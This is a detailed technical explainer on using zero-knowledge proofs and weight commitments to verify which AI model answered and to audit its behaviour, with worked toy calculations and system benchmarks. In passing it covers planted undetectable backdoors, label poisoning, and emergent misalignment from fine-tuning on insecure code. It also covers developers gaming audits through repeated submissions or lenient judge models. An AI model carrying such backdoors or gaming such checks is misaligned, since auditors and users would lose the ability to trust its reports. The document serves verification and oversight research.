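1. The lender commits to a new random polynomial, m.
2. The auditor picks a random point, say 4.
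3. The lender opens f + m and g + m at that point. Anyone can compute the commitments to these sums by adding the commitments to their parts.
4. The auditor checks that the two values are equal.

If m(4) is 80, both values are 55 + 80 = 135, or 38 modulo 97. Since m(4) was equally likely to be any number, the auditor learns nothing about f(4) from seeing 38. If the lender had used the weights 3, 6, 2 in the proof, the second value would have been 42. The lender has to use a new mask for each check, or the auditor could combine the values from several checks to cancel it. In *Artemis*, Lycklama and colleagues use masking to make a comparison like this one zero-knowledge, and their method works with any polynomial commitment scheme whose commitments can be added.

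For more complicated relations, the developer can make the opened value another private input to a zero-knowledge proof. In FlashProve-Next, Song evaluates blocks of weights at a public point, while the proof hides both the values and which blocks they came from.

### Many proofs from one commitment

Some systems skip these protections to save work. Lycklama and colleagues point out that ezkl, the toolkit in South and colleagues' tests, can tie a proof to a commitment at almost no extra cost by leaving out the blinding values, but the result is no longer zero-knowledge. (South and colleagues identified their models with a hash instead.)

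A proof system can easily leak committed data even when its designers aim for secrecy. VerITAS, a system for proving how someone edited a photograph, is presented as zero-knowledge, but *Artemis* explains that each VerITAS proof reveals values of the committed polynomial. Adding some randomness to the commitment would not fix this permanently, because the amount needed depends on the number of proofs, which nobody knows in advance.

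In the value encoding of the toy weights, h(X) = 68 + 29X + 3X² equals the weights at 1, 35 and 61. The lender can add s(X³ − 1), where s is a random number, without changing those three values. If s is 10, opening the new polynomial at 4 gives 86 instead of 38. This reveals nothing about the weights, because s could have been anything. A second opening at a different point would reveal some information about them, because s is the only random number hiding them.

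A second opening, at 2, gives 14. At 4, X³ − 1 is 63, which is nine times its value at 2, so the auditor can cancel s by subtracting nine times the second value from the first. The result, 57, equals h(4) − 9h(2), which depends only on the weights. In general, n random numbers protect n openings, and each further opening reveals another equation in the weights.

Halo2, the proof system that *Artemis* builds on, avoids the problem for the polynomials it creates within a single proof. The maximum number of times each polynomial will be opened is known in advance, so Halo2 adds that many random values to it, plus one more. But a commitment to a model's weights has to last through an unknown number of proofs.

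A FlashProve commitment takes the provider about 39 minutes to prepare and covers at most roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the same figures and adds that the system uses hash functions rather than the elliptic curves of KZG. Neither article explains the limit.

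The most likely reason is that the commitment contains a fixed amount of randomness. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Anthropic's technical report, describes how the provider encodes the weights before committing to them and how later proofs query that commitment. If each query uses up some of the original randomness, the provider has to stop before it runs out. Song indirectly supports this explanation. In FlashProve-Next, each proof adds fresh blinding to every value that depends on the weights, and Song writes that the secrecy guarantee therefore has "no opening-budget term". This suggests that the original has such a budget, but doesn't establish that the budget sets the limit at 16 million.

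At the prototype's speed, one H100 chip would take almost five years to make 16 million proofs, but a thousand chips would take less than two days. The provider would then have to make a new commitment with new randomness. It would also need to prove that the weights had not changed, or customers would have to take its word for it.

FlashProve's secrecy is also less well established in its fastest mode, which handles up to 64 requests in a batch and checks the weights with one set of queries for the whole batch. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's formal proof of zero knowledge covers only requests handled one at a time. This doesn't mean that batches leak anything, but a developer with valuable weights might want the proof extended to batches before using them.

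### What a perfect proof still discloses

The result of a zero-knowledge audit can itself reveal weights, even if the auditor asks only yes-or-no questions. Suppose the lender's weights are whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the auditor asks for a proof of whether the first weight is at least 8. The answer is no. The auditor then asks whether it is at least 4 (no), at least 2 (yes) and at least 3 (yes), and now knows that the weight is 3, although all four proofs were perfectly zero-knowledge.

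Ordinary audit results reveal little about the weights. A score on a test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it contains less than 10 bits of information, while eight billion four-bit weights take up 32 billion bits. A developer could track the total bits its audits have released and refuse requests that would return long outputs. But this total does not measure how sensitive each bit is. Revealing whether a company trained on stolen data takes only one bit, but could matter more to the company than revealing a million weights.

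Hiding the weights also does not stop a competitor from training a copy of the model on its answers, which customers receive with or without a proof.

Like ZkAudit, FlashProve discloses the model's architecture, although 智东西 notes that it hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts for each token. The architecture of Llama 4 Maverick, the open model that Anthropic tested, was already public. A proof for a secret model would reveal how many layers the model has, how wide they are and which operations they use.

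The commitments can also reveal sizes. A developer who publishes one commitment per tensor shows how many tensors the model has. A multilinear polynomial with 33 variables must hold between about 4.3 and 8.6 billion weights, unless the developer has added extra padding. Padding every list with zeros up to a larger standard size would hide the exact numbers but give the developer more data to process.

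### Hiding the architecture

To check a matrix multiplication, a verifier normally has to know the size of the matrix and where its inputs came from. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) attributes this dependence on the architecture to the fact that earlier work lacked a short commitment to an entire network and a common framework for models that combine different kinds of layers.

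The system represents a network as a graph in which each node is one basic matrix operation, then makes the proof in two stages.

1. *Reduction.* The prover starts with a claim about the network's final output and reduces it to claims about the values that went into the last operation. It continues back through the graph until it reaches the network's inputs and weights. Every kind of operation handles claims in the same format, so the prover can connect them in any arrangement.
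2. *Compression.* The record of these steps would reveal the graph. The prover therefore makes a second zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the first stage was done correctly, and gives the verifier only that.

For a network with M operations on n × n matrices, the prover's work grows in proportion to Mn², while the size of the proof and the time to check it grow with the logarithm of Mn. Doubling the number of operations therefore adds only a small fixed amount to the proof.

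Hiding the architecture makes some problems harder to spot. If the graph is public, an auditor can see whether a developer has committed to two separate networks and a switch that chooses between them. If the graph is hidden, the auditor needs another proof to rule this out, such as one showing that the graph belongs to an agreed family of designs. The developer would then disclose the family but could keep the number and sizes of the layers secret.

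## Whether facts about the weights settle questions about behaviour

A commitment identifies which model a developer's statements are about. Auditors usually want to know what that model does, for example whether it gives dangerous advice or treats two groups of borrowers alike. A proven fact about the weights may do little to answer such questions.

A model's weights don't determine its behaviour on their own. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open language model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Turning on this "thinking" mode left the weights unchanged but raised the share of unsafe answers at every size. In the model with 1.7 billion weights, the share rose from 31.7% to 40.8%.

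A model's behaviour also depends on its numerical settings. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026), Eamaz and Soltanalian ran GPT-2, a small language model, with the same weights but varied the precision of its cache, which stores intermediate results about earlier words. With the whole cache at eight bits, 99% of the predictions matched those of the 16-bit version. With half of the cache at four bits instead, only 85% matched. A commitment meant to determine behaviour therefore has to cover these settings as well as the weights.

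### Polynomials and networks

A random evaluation compares two lists of weights without running the model. When the lender opens 3 + 5X + 2X² at 4, the 4 is not an applicant and the result, 55, is not a credit score. The check catches a change to a single weight in a trillion because two different polynomials of low degree have different values at almost every point. Two models that behave differently may still agree on most inputs, so testing a few random inputs could miss a change in behaviour.

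Networks have no such property. Many contain units called ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for all others. Suppose the lender adds one to its model, so that each applicant's total rises by max(0, x − 50), where x is the first number describing the applicant. Only applicants whose x is above 50 get a different total. If one applicant in a million has such an x, a test on 1,000 random applicants has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one.

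The Schwartz–Zippel lemma still applies here, but it gives only a weak bound. Modulo 97, a polynomial that equals max(0, x − 50) for every x from 0 to 96 is zero at 51 points, so its degree must be at least 51. With a degree that high, the lemma allows it to match the zero polynomial at more than half of all points. The bound is much stronger for the weights, because a trillion weights make a polynomial of degree just under a trillion in a field of about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, while a ReLU has a degree comparable to the size of the field.

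A check on the weights can also show a change when a check on behaviour shows none. If a developer swaps two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, the model's answers stay the same, but the weights are in a different order, so the polynomial that encodes them will almost certainly have a different value at a random point.

### What a test score supports

An auditor usually has to run a model to learn how it behaves. Suppose a developer proves that the committed model passed n tests, which the auditor drew at random from a large collection of inputs. If the model fails on a share p of that collection, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large. If the model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate on the collection is below 0.3%.

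If the model answers 870 of 1,000 questions correctly, the same reasoning puts its accuracy on the whole collection within about two percentage points of 87%.

A 0.3% limit on the failure rate is a weak guarantee when failures are rare but serious. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a billion queries would produce three million failures. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the auditor would need about three billion passes, each with a proof.

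Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by measuring how likely the model is to produce a harmful answer, even when it doesn't produce one. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest 1 in 100,000 will have a probability of about 1.7%.

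The team used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Computing the probability of one specific answer takes a single pass through the model, so a developer could prove both these measurements and ordinary scores. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as real queries.

A proven score also depends on how the answers were marked. Latif and colleagues used other language models as judges and warn that rates from different judges are not interchangeable. If the judge is a model, the proof must also fix its weights and instructions, or the developer could pick a lenient judge.

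These figures do not measure how a model behaves on inputs that someone chooses deliberately. Someone trying to misuse a model may try thousands of variations on a question that nearly worked, rather than drawing questions at random. The developer could also be the adversary. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant hidden behaviour that no efficient test of its answers will find. Kaneko (2026) showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that behaviour planted only through the labels on training data lacks this protection.

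### Keeping the questions secret until the commitment

The 3/n rule assumes that the developer fixed the model without knowing the questions, which is why the commitment has to come first.

Eamaz and Soltanalian use a bound that holds for every possible model at once, so it stays valid even if the developer chose the model after reading the questions. It requires far more tests, because the number grows with the number of bits needed to describe the model. In the bound's simplest form, a model with eight billion four-bit weights would have to pass about 32 billion tests to show that its failure rate is below 50%. If the developer commits to the weights before seeing the questions, five passed tests are enough. Eamaz and Soltanalian reduce the number of tests their bound requires by counting models that behave identically as one, but an auditor who can insist that the developer commit first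 doesn't need the bound at all.

The auditor can fairly easily keep its questions secret until the developer has committed to the weights. It can write them privately and publish a hash of the full set, so that it can later prove it didn't tailor them to this developer. Once the developer has committed, a public source of randomness can select which questions to use.

Keeping the test questions secret afterwards is harder, because the developer sees them when it makes the proof. Unless the test runs in an enclave, the auditor needs new questions for every version of the model.

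Repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence, even when each attempt uses new questions. A model that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. If a developer submits 20 such models, each tested on its own set of questions, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Publishing only that result would make the model look better than it is, so the auditor should keep a public record of every commitment submitted, including those for models that failed.

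### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

An auditor can calculate some properties of a model's behaviour from its weights, without sampling inputs. The lender's model, with weights 3, 5 and 2, gives the applicant (2, 3, 0) a total of 21 and approves the loan. If each of the applicant's three numbers might be wrong by up to 0.1, the total can change by at most 0.1 × (3 + 5 + 2) = 1. The total therefore stays at 20 or above, and the model approves the loan for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

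This property is called *local robustness*. Proving it for a network takes more work because ReLUs and similar functions are not straight lines. CROWN, an established method, encloses each of them between two lines. For example, if the input z to a ReLU is between −1 and 3, the output is never below z and never above 0.75(z + 1). CROWN works backwards through the layers, combining these lines into limits on the final scores that depend only on the original input. If the limits show that the score for the model's chosen answer is always higher than every other answer's, no input in the range can change the answer.

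Zhong and colleagues built PANDA, a system that proves such results for committed networks. The developer searches for good lines as usual, outside the proof, and then proves only that the lines are valid. For the upper line on a ReLU, checking the two ends of the range is enough. Smoother functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, also need checks at the points, at most two, where the curve has the same slope as the line.

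The largest networks they tested recognise handwritten digits and have 2.9 million weights. With ReLUs, one proof took 226 seconds to make on a single processor core and 10 seconds to check. With smoother activation functions, it took about 330 seconds to make and 14 to check. CROWN alone took less than half a second. The team timed a version without the zero-knowledge features and expects that adding those features would slow the prover only by a small constant factor.

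These guarantees about behaviour are real but narrow. Each proof covers only inputs close to one particular input, and the work grows with the cube of the layers' width. CROWN can also fail to certify a robust model. A robust answer may still be wrong, since a classifier that labels every image a 7 is robust.

A proof can cover a whole population instead of only the inputs near one example. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, point out that a fairness score proved on one dataset may not hold for other people. Their system calculates a limit on unfairness from the weights and some summary statistics, such as the difference between two groups' averages on each input variable, which might come from a census. Suppose the averages for two groups of loan applicants differ by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 on three variables. With weights of 3, 5 and 2, the groups' average weighted totals must differ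 by 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3, whoever the individual applicants are.

For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues bound how much the gap can grow from one layer to the next using the *spectral norm* of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Proving such a bound for a network with 47 million weights took them 343 seconds. The true gap may be much smaller than the bound, and Zhong and colleagues consider bounds of this kind weaker than their own. The guarantee also no longer holds if the actual applicants don't fit the statistics.

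Robustness and fairness in these senses have exact mathematical definitions. Nobody has a comparable definition of "never gives dangerous advice", so a developer could not use this method to prove that a model meets that standard, even if the proofs took no time.

### Proving how much a model has changed

An auditor who has thoroughly tested one version of a model may be satisfied to know that the next version is close to it. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, describe proofs that the difference between two committed versions stays within an agreed limit. They offer three kinds of limit:

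- *Sparsity* limits how many weights changed.
- *Rank* limits how complicated the change to a matrix is. A change has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and rank eight if it is the sum of eight such changes but no fewer. LoRA, the common fine-tuning method, produces changes of low rank by design.
- *Norm* limits the overall size of the change.

The sparsity proof multiplies each weight by a random number and adds the results. Suppose the lender updates the weights 3, 5, 2 to 3, 5, 4 and claims that only one weight changed. It commits to the list of changes, 0, 0, 2, and proves that at most one entry is not zero. The verifier picks random multipliers, say 7, 11 and 4. The old weights give 21 + 55 + 8 = 84 and the new ones give 92. The difference, 8, matches the declared change, 4 × 2. If the lender had secretly raised the second weight by 1 as well, the difference would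 have been 19. In the real protocol, the lender proves this without revealing which weight changed.

To prove a limit on the rank of a change to the weights, the developer writes each matrix as a polynomial in two variables. A change with the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) becomes 3 + 4Y + 6X + 8XY, which factors into (1 + 2X)(3 + 4Y) because the change has rank one. The developer commits to the two factors, and the verifier checks the equation at a random point. At X = 4 and Y = 7, both sides equal 279. In the protocol as Shang and Chen describe it, the developer opens both versions' polynomials at that point, so the protocol would need a mask to avoid revealing equations about the weights.

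Rounding can also make an honest developer fail this test. A rank-one change with rows (0.6, 0.9) and (1.2, 1.8) rounds to (1, 1) and (1, 2), which has rank two. To pass, the developer would have to keep the LoRA matrices separate from the original weights or commit to the new weights at higher precision.

The norm proof seems to miss some changes well over the permitted norm. The developer gives each weight's change a random plus or minus sign, adds up the signed changes and proves that the total is within a threshold, then repeats this with new signs. With 100 repetitions and a 1% allowance for error, the published formula sets the threshold at about 4.5 times the permitted norm. If only one weight changes, every total is that change with a plus or minus sign, so a change four times the permitted norm would pass every time. This contradicts Shang and Chen's report that the test detects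 any change more than 10% over the permitted norm. Proving a bound on the sum of the squared changes directly would avoid the problem.

The proofs are fast because they cover only the change and don't require running the model. For a language model with seven billion weights, Shang and Chen needed 8.2 minutes on one A100 chip to make a 3.8-megabyte proof, which took 310 milliseconds to check. That model is about 2,400 times the size of the largest that Zhong and colleagues certified. But the two systems prove very different things, and Shang and Chen say that theirs does not certify behaviour.

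### Whether a small change has a small effect

The lender's model rejects the applicant (1, 2, 3), whose total is 19. Raising the first weight from 3 to 4, the smallest possible change, brings the total to 20 and reverses the decision. Large models can be just as sensitive. Editing a single "super weight" wrecked Llama-7B, and a sparsity proof that allows one changed weight would accept that edit.

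Shang and Chen argue that limits on drift are still useful because harmful changes, such as removing a model's safety training, tend to be larger or higher in rank than those from ordinary fine-tuning. At least one experiment provides evidence against the claim about rank. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. This kind of training can make a model's answers harmful in general, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*.

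| Highest rank allowed in the update | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

A policy that allowed changes up to rank eight would have accepted the two most harmful updates and rejected the least harmful. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so it strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. They found no peak in harm at low rank in versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion weights, so the pattern may not be common, but it does show that low rank does not make an update safe.

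Mathematics does provide a link between the size of a change and its effect, but usually a loose one. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a limit for simple ReLU networks with d layers. If the change to each layer has a spectral norm of at most 1/d of that layer's own, the output changes by at most

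e × B × (product of the layers' norms) × (sum of the relative changes),

where e is about 2.718 and B is the largest possible size of the input. Take a network with 32 layers, inputs of size at most 1, and a change of 0.1% to each layer. If every layer has a norm of 1, the output can move by at most 2.718 × 0.032, or about 0.09. If every layer has a norm of 2, the product is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and the limit rises to about 370 million. The real effect may be tiny, but the bound can't establish that.

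A better approach is to ask which weights may change as well as how many. Eamaz and Soltanalian point out that a rule allowing any r weights to change has to allow for the most sensitive ones, so a single sensitive weight can ruin the guarantee for all the rest. They instead select particular weights in a model's last layer and add up the largest effects that changes to them could have on the scores. If the total is less than the gap between the scores of the model's top choice and the runner-up, those changes can't alter the prediction.

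Researchers found 50,623 weights in a version of GPT-2 whose signs could be flipped, in any combination, without changing any prediction on 23,735 test passages. Each weight in this version's last layer had only two possible values. For OLMoE, a newer model with about seven billion weights, they selected 27,550. Tests on 8,192 fresh passages indicated a chance below about 0.2% that any permitted combination would change a prediction on new text. These guarantees cover only changes to the last layer, but they are about what the model predicts. A developer could in principle prove that an update changed only weights on such a list.

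The most direct option is to compare the two versions' outputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) defines two kinds of equivalence. Two networks are *ε-equivalent* on a set of inputs if their outputs never differ by more than ε, and *top-1 equivalent* if they always give the same top answer. Verification tools try to prove equivalence by passing a whole region of inputs through both networks together and tracking how much the two can differ. These tools rely on the same kind of bounds as CROWN, so a developer might be able to prove that two committed versions are equivalent much as PANDA proves robustness for one, though probably only for networks similar in size to those PANDA handles.

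## What it costs to prove that the committed model gave an answer

The developer has to run the model on whichever behavioural test an auditor picks, and a proof of the result has to cover that computation. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. A verifier who repeated them would need the weights and about as much computing power as the developer. Many proof systems avoid this by reducing each matrix multiplication to a claim about the weight polynomial's value at one random point. The developer can then prove this claim by opening the commitment at that point.

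### Proving a matrix product

Suppose one layer has a weight matrix W with rows (3, 5) and (2, 0), as in the CommitLLM example. Two tokens reach the layer with activations (1, 2) and (2, 1), which form the columns of a matrix A. The product Y = WA has rows (13, 11) and (2, 4).

The developer writes each matrix as a multilinear polynomial, with one variable for the row and one for the column:

- W(r, c) = 3 + 2c − r − 4rc
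- A(r, c) = 1 + r + c − 2rc
- Y(r, c) = 13 − 11r − 2c + 4rc

Rows and columns count from zero, so W(0, 1) is 5. The usual rule for multiplying matrices becomes

Y(r, c) = W(r, 0) × A(0, c) + W(r, 1) × A(1, c).

The rule holds when r and c are 0 or 1, because those are the entries of the matrices. Both sides are multilinear, so it also holds for every other r and c. Sumcheck tests the rule at a random point:

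1. **Pick a point in the product.** The verifier chooses r = 7 and c = 3 and calculates Y(7, 3) = 14 from the claimed product.
2. **Send a short polynomial.** The developer must now show that W(7, 0) × A(0, 3) + W(7, 1) × A(1, 3) is 14. It sends g(X) = W(7, X) × A(X, 3), which is −16 − 84X + 130X².
3. **Check the sum.** The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = −16 + 30 = 14.
4. **Pick a second point.** The verifier chooses X = 4 and calculates g(4) = 1,728.
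5. **Open the weights.** The developer opens its commitment to show that W(7, 4) is −108. The verifier calculates A(4, 3) = −16 from the activations and confirms that −108 × −16 = 1,728.

The last step depends on the polynomial commitment. If the developer had claimed that the first entry of Y was 14 instead of 13, Y(7, 3) would be 26 and the true g would fail the check in step 3, so the developer would have to send a false polynomial. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, in a large field this polynomial would almost certainly give the wrong value at the verifier's second point. To pass step 5, the developer would then have to open W(7, 4) to a value other than −108, which the commitment prevents.

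For larger matrices, the developer numbers the rows and columns in binary and uses one variable for each bit. If the matrices share a dimension of 4,096, steps 2 to 4 run 12 times, once for each bit, and the proof still ends with one evaluation of the weights. In a real network the verifier doesn't have the activations either. The claim that A(4, 3) is −16 becomes a claim about the output of the previous layer, and the developer works backwards layer by layer to the prompt, which the verifier knows. A zero-knowledge version also masks g and the opened value, since both depend on the weights.

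Sumcheck adds few multiplications. Passing 1,024 tokens through a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 17 billion multiplications. To prove the result, the developer mainly has to combine the rows of W using one set of random multipliers and the columns of A using another, which takes about 21 million. But these multiplications are in a large finite field, and GPUs are much slower at them than at the low-precision arithmetic they were designed for. The developer also has to open the commitment and prove all the steps that are not matrix products.

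### Rounding and lookup tables

Quantised numbers grow as a network multiplies and adds them. A sum of 4,096 products of eight-bit integers can reach 67 million, but the next layer expects eight-bit inputs, so the model has to scale the result down and round it. Finite fields have no rounding operation, so the developer supplies the rounded result and a remainder, as in ZkAudit, and uses a lookup table to show that the remainder is in the allowed range. Without the table, the developer could choose any result and make up the difference with the remainder.

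Lookup tables also handle functions that are awkward to write as polynomials. An eight-bit input has only 256 possible values, so a public table can list the correct output for each one. The developer must then prove that every input–output pair it used is in the table.

A common method compares two sums of fractions. Suppose a table contains 2, 3 and 5, and the developer looked up 3, 5 and 3. The developer commits to these values and to the number of times it used each table entry, which is 0, 2 and 1. The verifier picks a random X, and the developer proves that

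1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 3) = 0/(X − 2) + 2/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 5).

At X = 4, both sides equal 1. If the developer had looked up a 6, the left side would include 1/(X − 6), and no set of counts on the right could make the two sides equal except at a few values of X. Sumcheck can prove each sum. For a table of pairs, the developer first combines each pair into a single number using a random multiplier.

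Tables quickly become too long as precision rises. A 16-bit input needs 65,536 rows and a 32-bit input needs 4.3 billion. zkLLM, the 2024 system that Anchuri and colleagues used for comparison, avoids this for *softmax*, the step that turns attention scores into shares. Softmax uses exponentials, and e⁻²³ is e⁻²⁰ × e⁻³, so the developer can look up each digit separately and multiply the results. Two tables of ten rows then replace one table of a hundred.

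### Tying the proof to the commitment

With sumcheck, the proof of each matrix product ends with an opening of the weight commitment, so the proof is already tied to the committed weights. Systems such as ZkAudit, which lay out the computation as a grid, need an extra step. The developer copies the weights into the grid and makes new commitments to its columns, but a verifier can't yet tell whether those weights match the published commitment.

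ZkAudit solves this by hashing the weights again inside the proof. In *Artemis*, Lycklama and colleagues found that checks against the commitment can take more than 90% of the prover's time for some models, leaving less than 10% for the neural network itself. Their own method replaces the hashing with a random evaluation. For the toy weights 3, 5 and 2, it works as follows:

1. The developer commits to the grid, including its copy of the weights.
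2. The verifier picks a random point, say 4.
3. The developer adds rows to the grid that evaluate the polynomial from the last weight to the first. It starts with 2, then calculates 2 × 4 + 5 = 13 and 13 × 4 + 3 = 55.
4. The developer opens the published commitment at 4, and the verifier checks that the two values match.

In the real protocol, a mask covers the value 55 in both places. The developer must not know the point before step 1, because otherwise it could run the model with the weights 3, 6 and 2, whose value at 4 is 59, and adjust the extra rows by −4 to hide the difference.

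The calculation in step 3, called Horner's method, takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, far fewer operations than hashing. It also avoids storing the powers of the random point in the grid, which made the whole proof for GPT-2 22% faster than a simpler version of the same idea. If a model's weights are in several commitments, the developer combines the commitments using another random number and opens only the combination.

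For VGG, an image classifier, Artemis reduced the overhead of the commitment check from 11.5 times to 1.1 times. If these figures compare proving times with and without the check, the check's share of total proving time fell from about 91% to about 9%. A developer can therefore prove many different statements about the same weights without repeating the hashing each time.

### How the cost fell

In the 2024 tests by South and colleagues, proving one token from nanoGPT took 46 minutes. ZKML, a 2024 compiler by some of the researchers behind ZkAudit, could handle a version of GPT-2 hundreds of times larger than nanoGPT, but one proof took more than an hour. Both systems used grids, while ZKTorch (2025) proves each basic operation with a protocol designed for it, then merges the small proofs into one. This cut the time for GPT-2 to about ten minutes.

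zkLLM combined sumcheck with lookups and ran on a GPU. In the tests by Anchuri and colleagues, it took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has more than 50 times as many weights as the smallest GPT-2. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, argue that zkLLM is less complete than this suggests, because it concentrates on particular parts of the computation, such as softmax. They also describe zkGPT, a 2025 system, as a partial implementation that handles only one token.

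DeepProve was designed to prove every token of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time and feeds each back in before choosing the next. Proving this process directly would take work that grows with the square of the answer's length, or require a computationally heavy simulation of computer memory. Gailly and colleagues instead start from the finished answer. Given the prompt and the answer together, a language model calculates in one pass which token it would choose at every position, so the developer can prove that pass and show that each choice matches the next token of the answer.

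The system proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. At that rate, a 100-token answer from GPT-2 takes about 35 seconds to prove. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Proving is reportedly 20 to 60 times faster than with earlier systems, without any significant loss of accuracy. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

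NanoZK, also from 2026, makes a separate proof for each layer. The developer can then produce the proofs for different layers at the same time, but must also show that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

ZKTorch uses the KZG commitment scheme, and ZKML can use either KZG or a scheme with no secret setup. zkLLM uses Hyrax, another elliptic-curve scheme with no secret setup. Sumcheck and lookups work with any suitable polynomial commitment, so a developer can choose one for its speed, proof size or assumptions.

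Even with these advances, the best zero-knowledge methods were still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026). The paper based this figure on zkLLM and considered the methods infeasible for large models.

### What TensorCommitments leaves out

The February 2026 paper *TensorCommitments* seems to offer an alternative that needs much less computation, since the provider does only 0.97% more work than in a normal run. It extends the idea behind KZG to polynomials in several variables, so a provider can commit to a tensor of activations without first flattening it into a list. The provider arranges these commitments in a tree and opens the parts the verifier asks for.

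As with weights, a valid opening doesn't show that the committed value is correct. If a provider in the matrix example committed to an output of 14 instead of 13, it could still produce a valid opening for 14. To find the error, the verifier has to calculate 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 itself, using its own copy of the weights.

TensorCommitments therefore lets a verifier who has the weights check selected layers, while preventing the provider from changing its claims afterward. It gives no direct evidence about the other layers, and it doesn't prove that a hidden model gave an answer, so it competes with CommitLLM rather than DeepProve. Its small overhead helps someone renting computers to run an open model, but not an auditor of a secret one.

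### FlashProve

FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, was a large step forward in November 2026. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proofs for this model came from an open-source system called VerInf. 智东西 gives figures for both:

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
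| Hardware for proving | One DGX Spark, a desktop computer | One H100 GPU with 24 processor cores |
| Time to prove about 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds, or about 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 |
| Size of proof | 93.6 GB | about 19 MB |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

An H100 is much faster than a DGX Spark, so better hardware explains part of the gain in proving speed, but it can't explain why the proof is about 5,000 times smaller.

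The provider first encodes the weights and commits to them, which takes about 39 minutes. It keeps about 2 GB of extra data for later proofs and publishes about 6.5 MB, which each customer downloads once. When a customer wants a proof, the provider runs the request again on separate hardware and records every matrix product, rounding step and lookup. It then proves that these steps used the committed weights and led to the stated answer.

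FlashProve uses sumcheck but not KZG. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that each proof contains about 2,000 sumchecks and that the commitment relies on a hash function called BLAKE2. Hashing takes much less computation than a KZG commitment, which requires elliptic-curve arithmetic for every number in the list. In many systems the developer has to commit not only to the weights but also to a new set of intermediate results for each request. The drawback is that the proof is large. FlashProve's complete proof for one request takes 18.78 MB, whereas a KZG opening takes 48 bytes.

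Three other design choices make such a large model manageable:

- **Proving only the experts in use.** Each expert layer in Llama 4 Maverick has 128 specialised experts, of which the model uses one for each token, plus one expert that every token shares. Only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active for any token, and the work of proving depends on this smaller number. The proof also shows that the model picked the right expert, since otherwise the provider could substitute one that gives a different answer.
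- **Loading the weights in pieces.** The weights take up 232 GB, nearly three times the memory of an H100. FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and moves them to the GPU one segment at a time. The computer needs about 290 GB of main memory.
- **Handling requests in batches.** Requests in a batch share some of the work. On its own, one request of 1,024 tokens takes 58 seconds. A batch of 24 takes 223 seconds, which raises the speed from about 18 tokens a second to 110.

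Larger batches help only a little. Razzaq reports 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, but according to Anthropic's guide, batches of that size are unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

### What one FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, not only those in the answer, and most of them may belong to the prompt. In the main test, each proof covered the model's computation over the whole 1,024-token window but, as 智东西 explains, confirmed only one output token, the first after the prompt.

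The proofs in the main test confirmed 24 tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. Confirming one token would be enough for a multiple-choice question whose answer is a single letter, but not for an essay, because the provider could use the committed model for the first word and another model for the rest.

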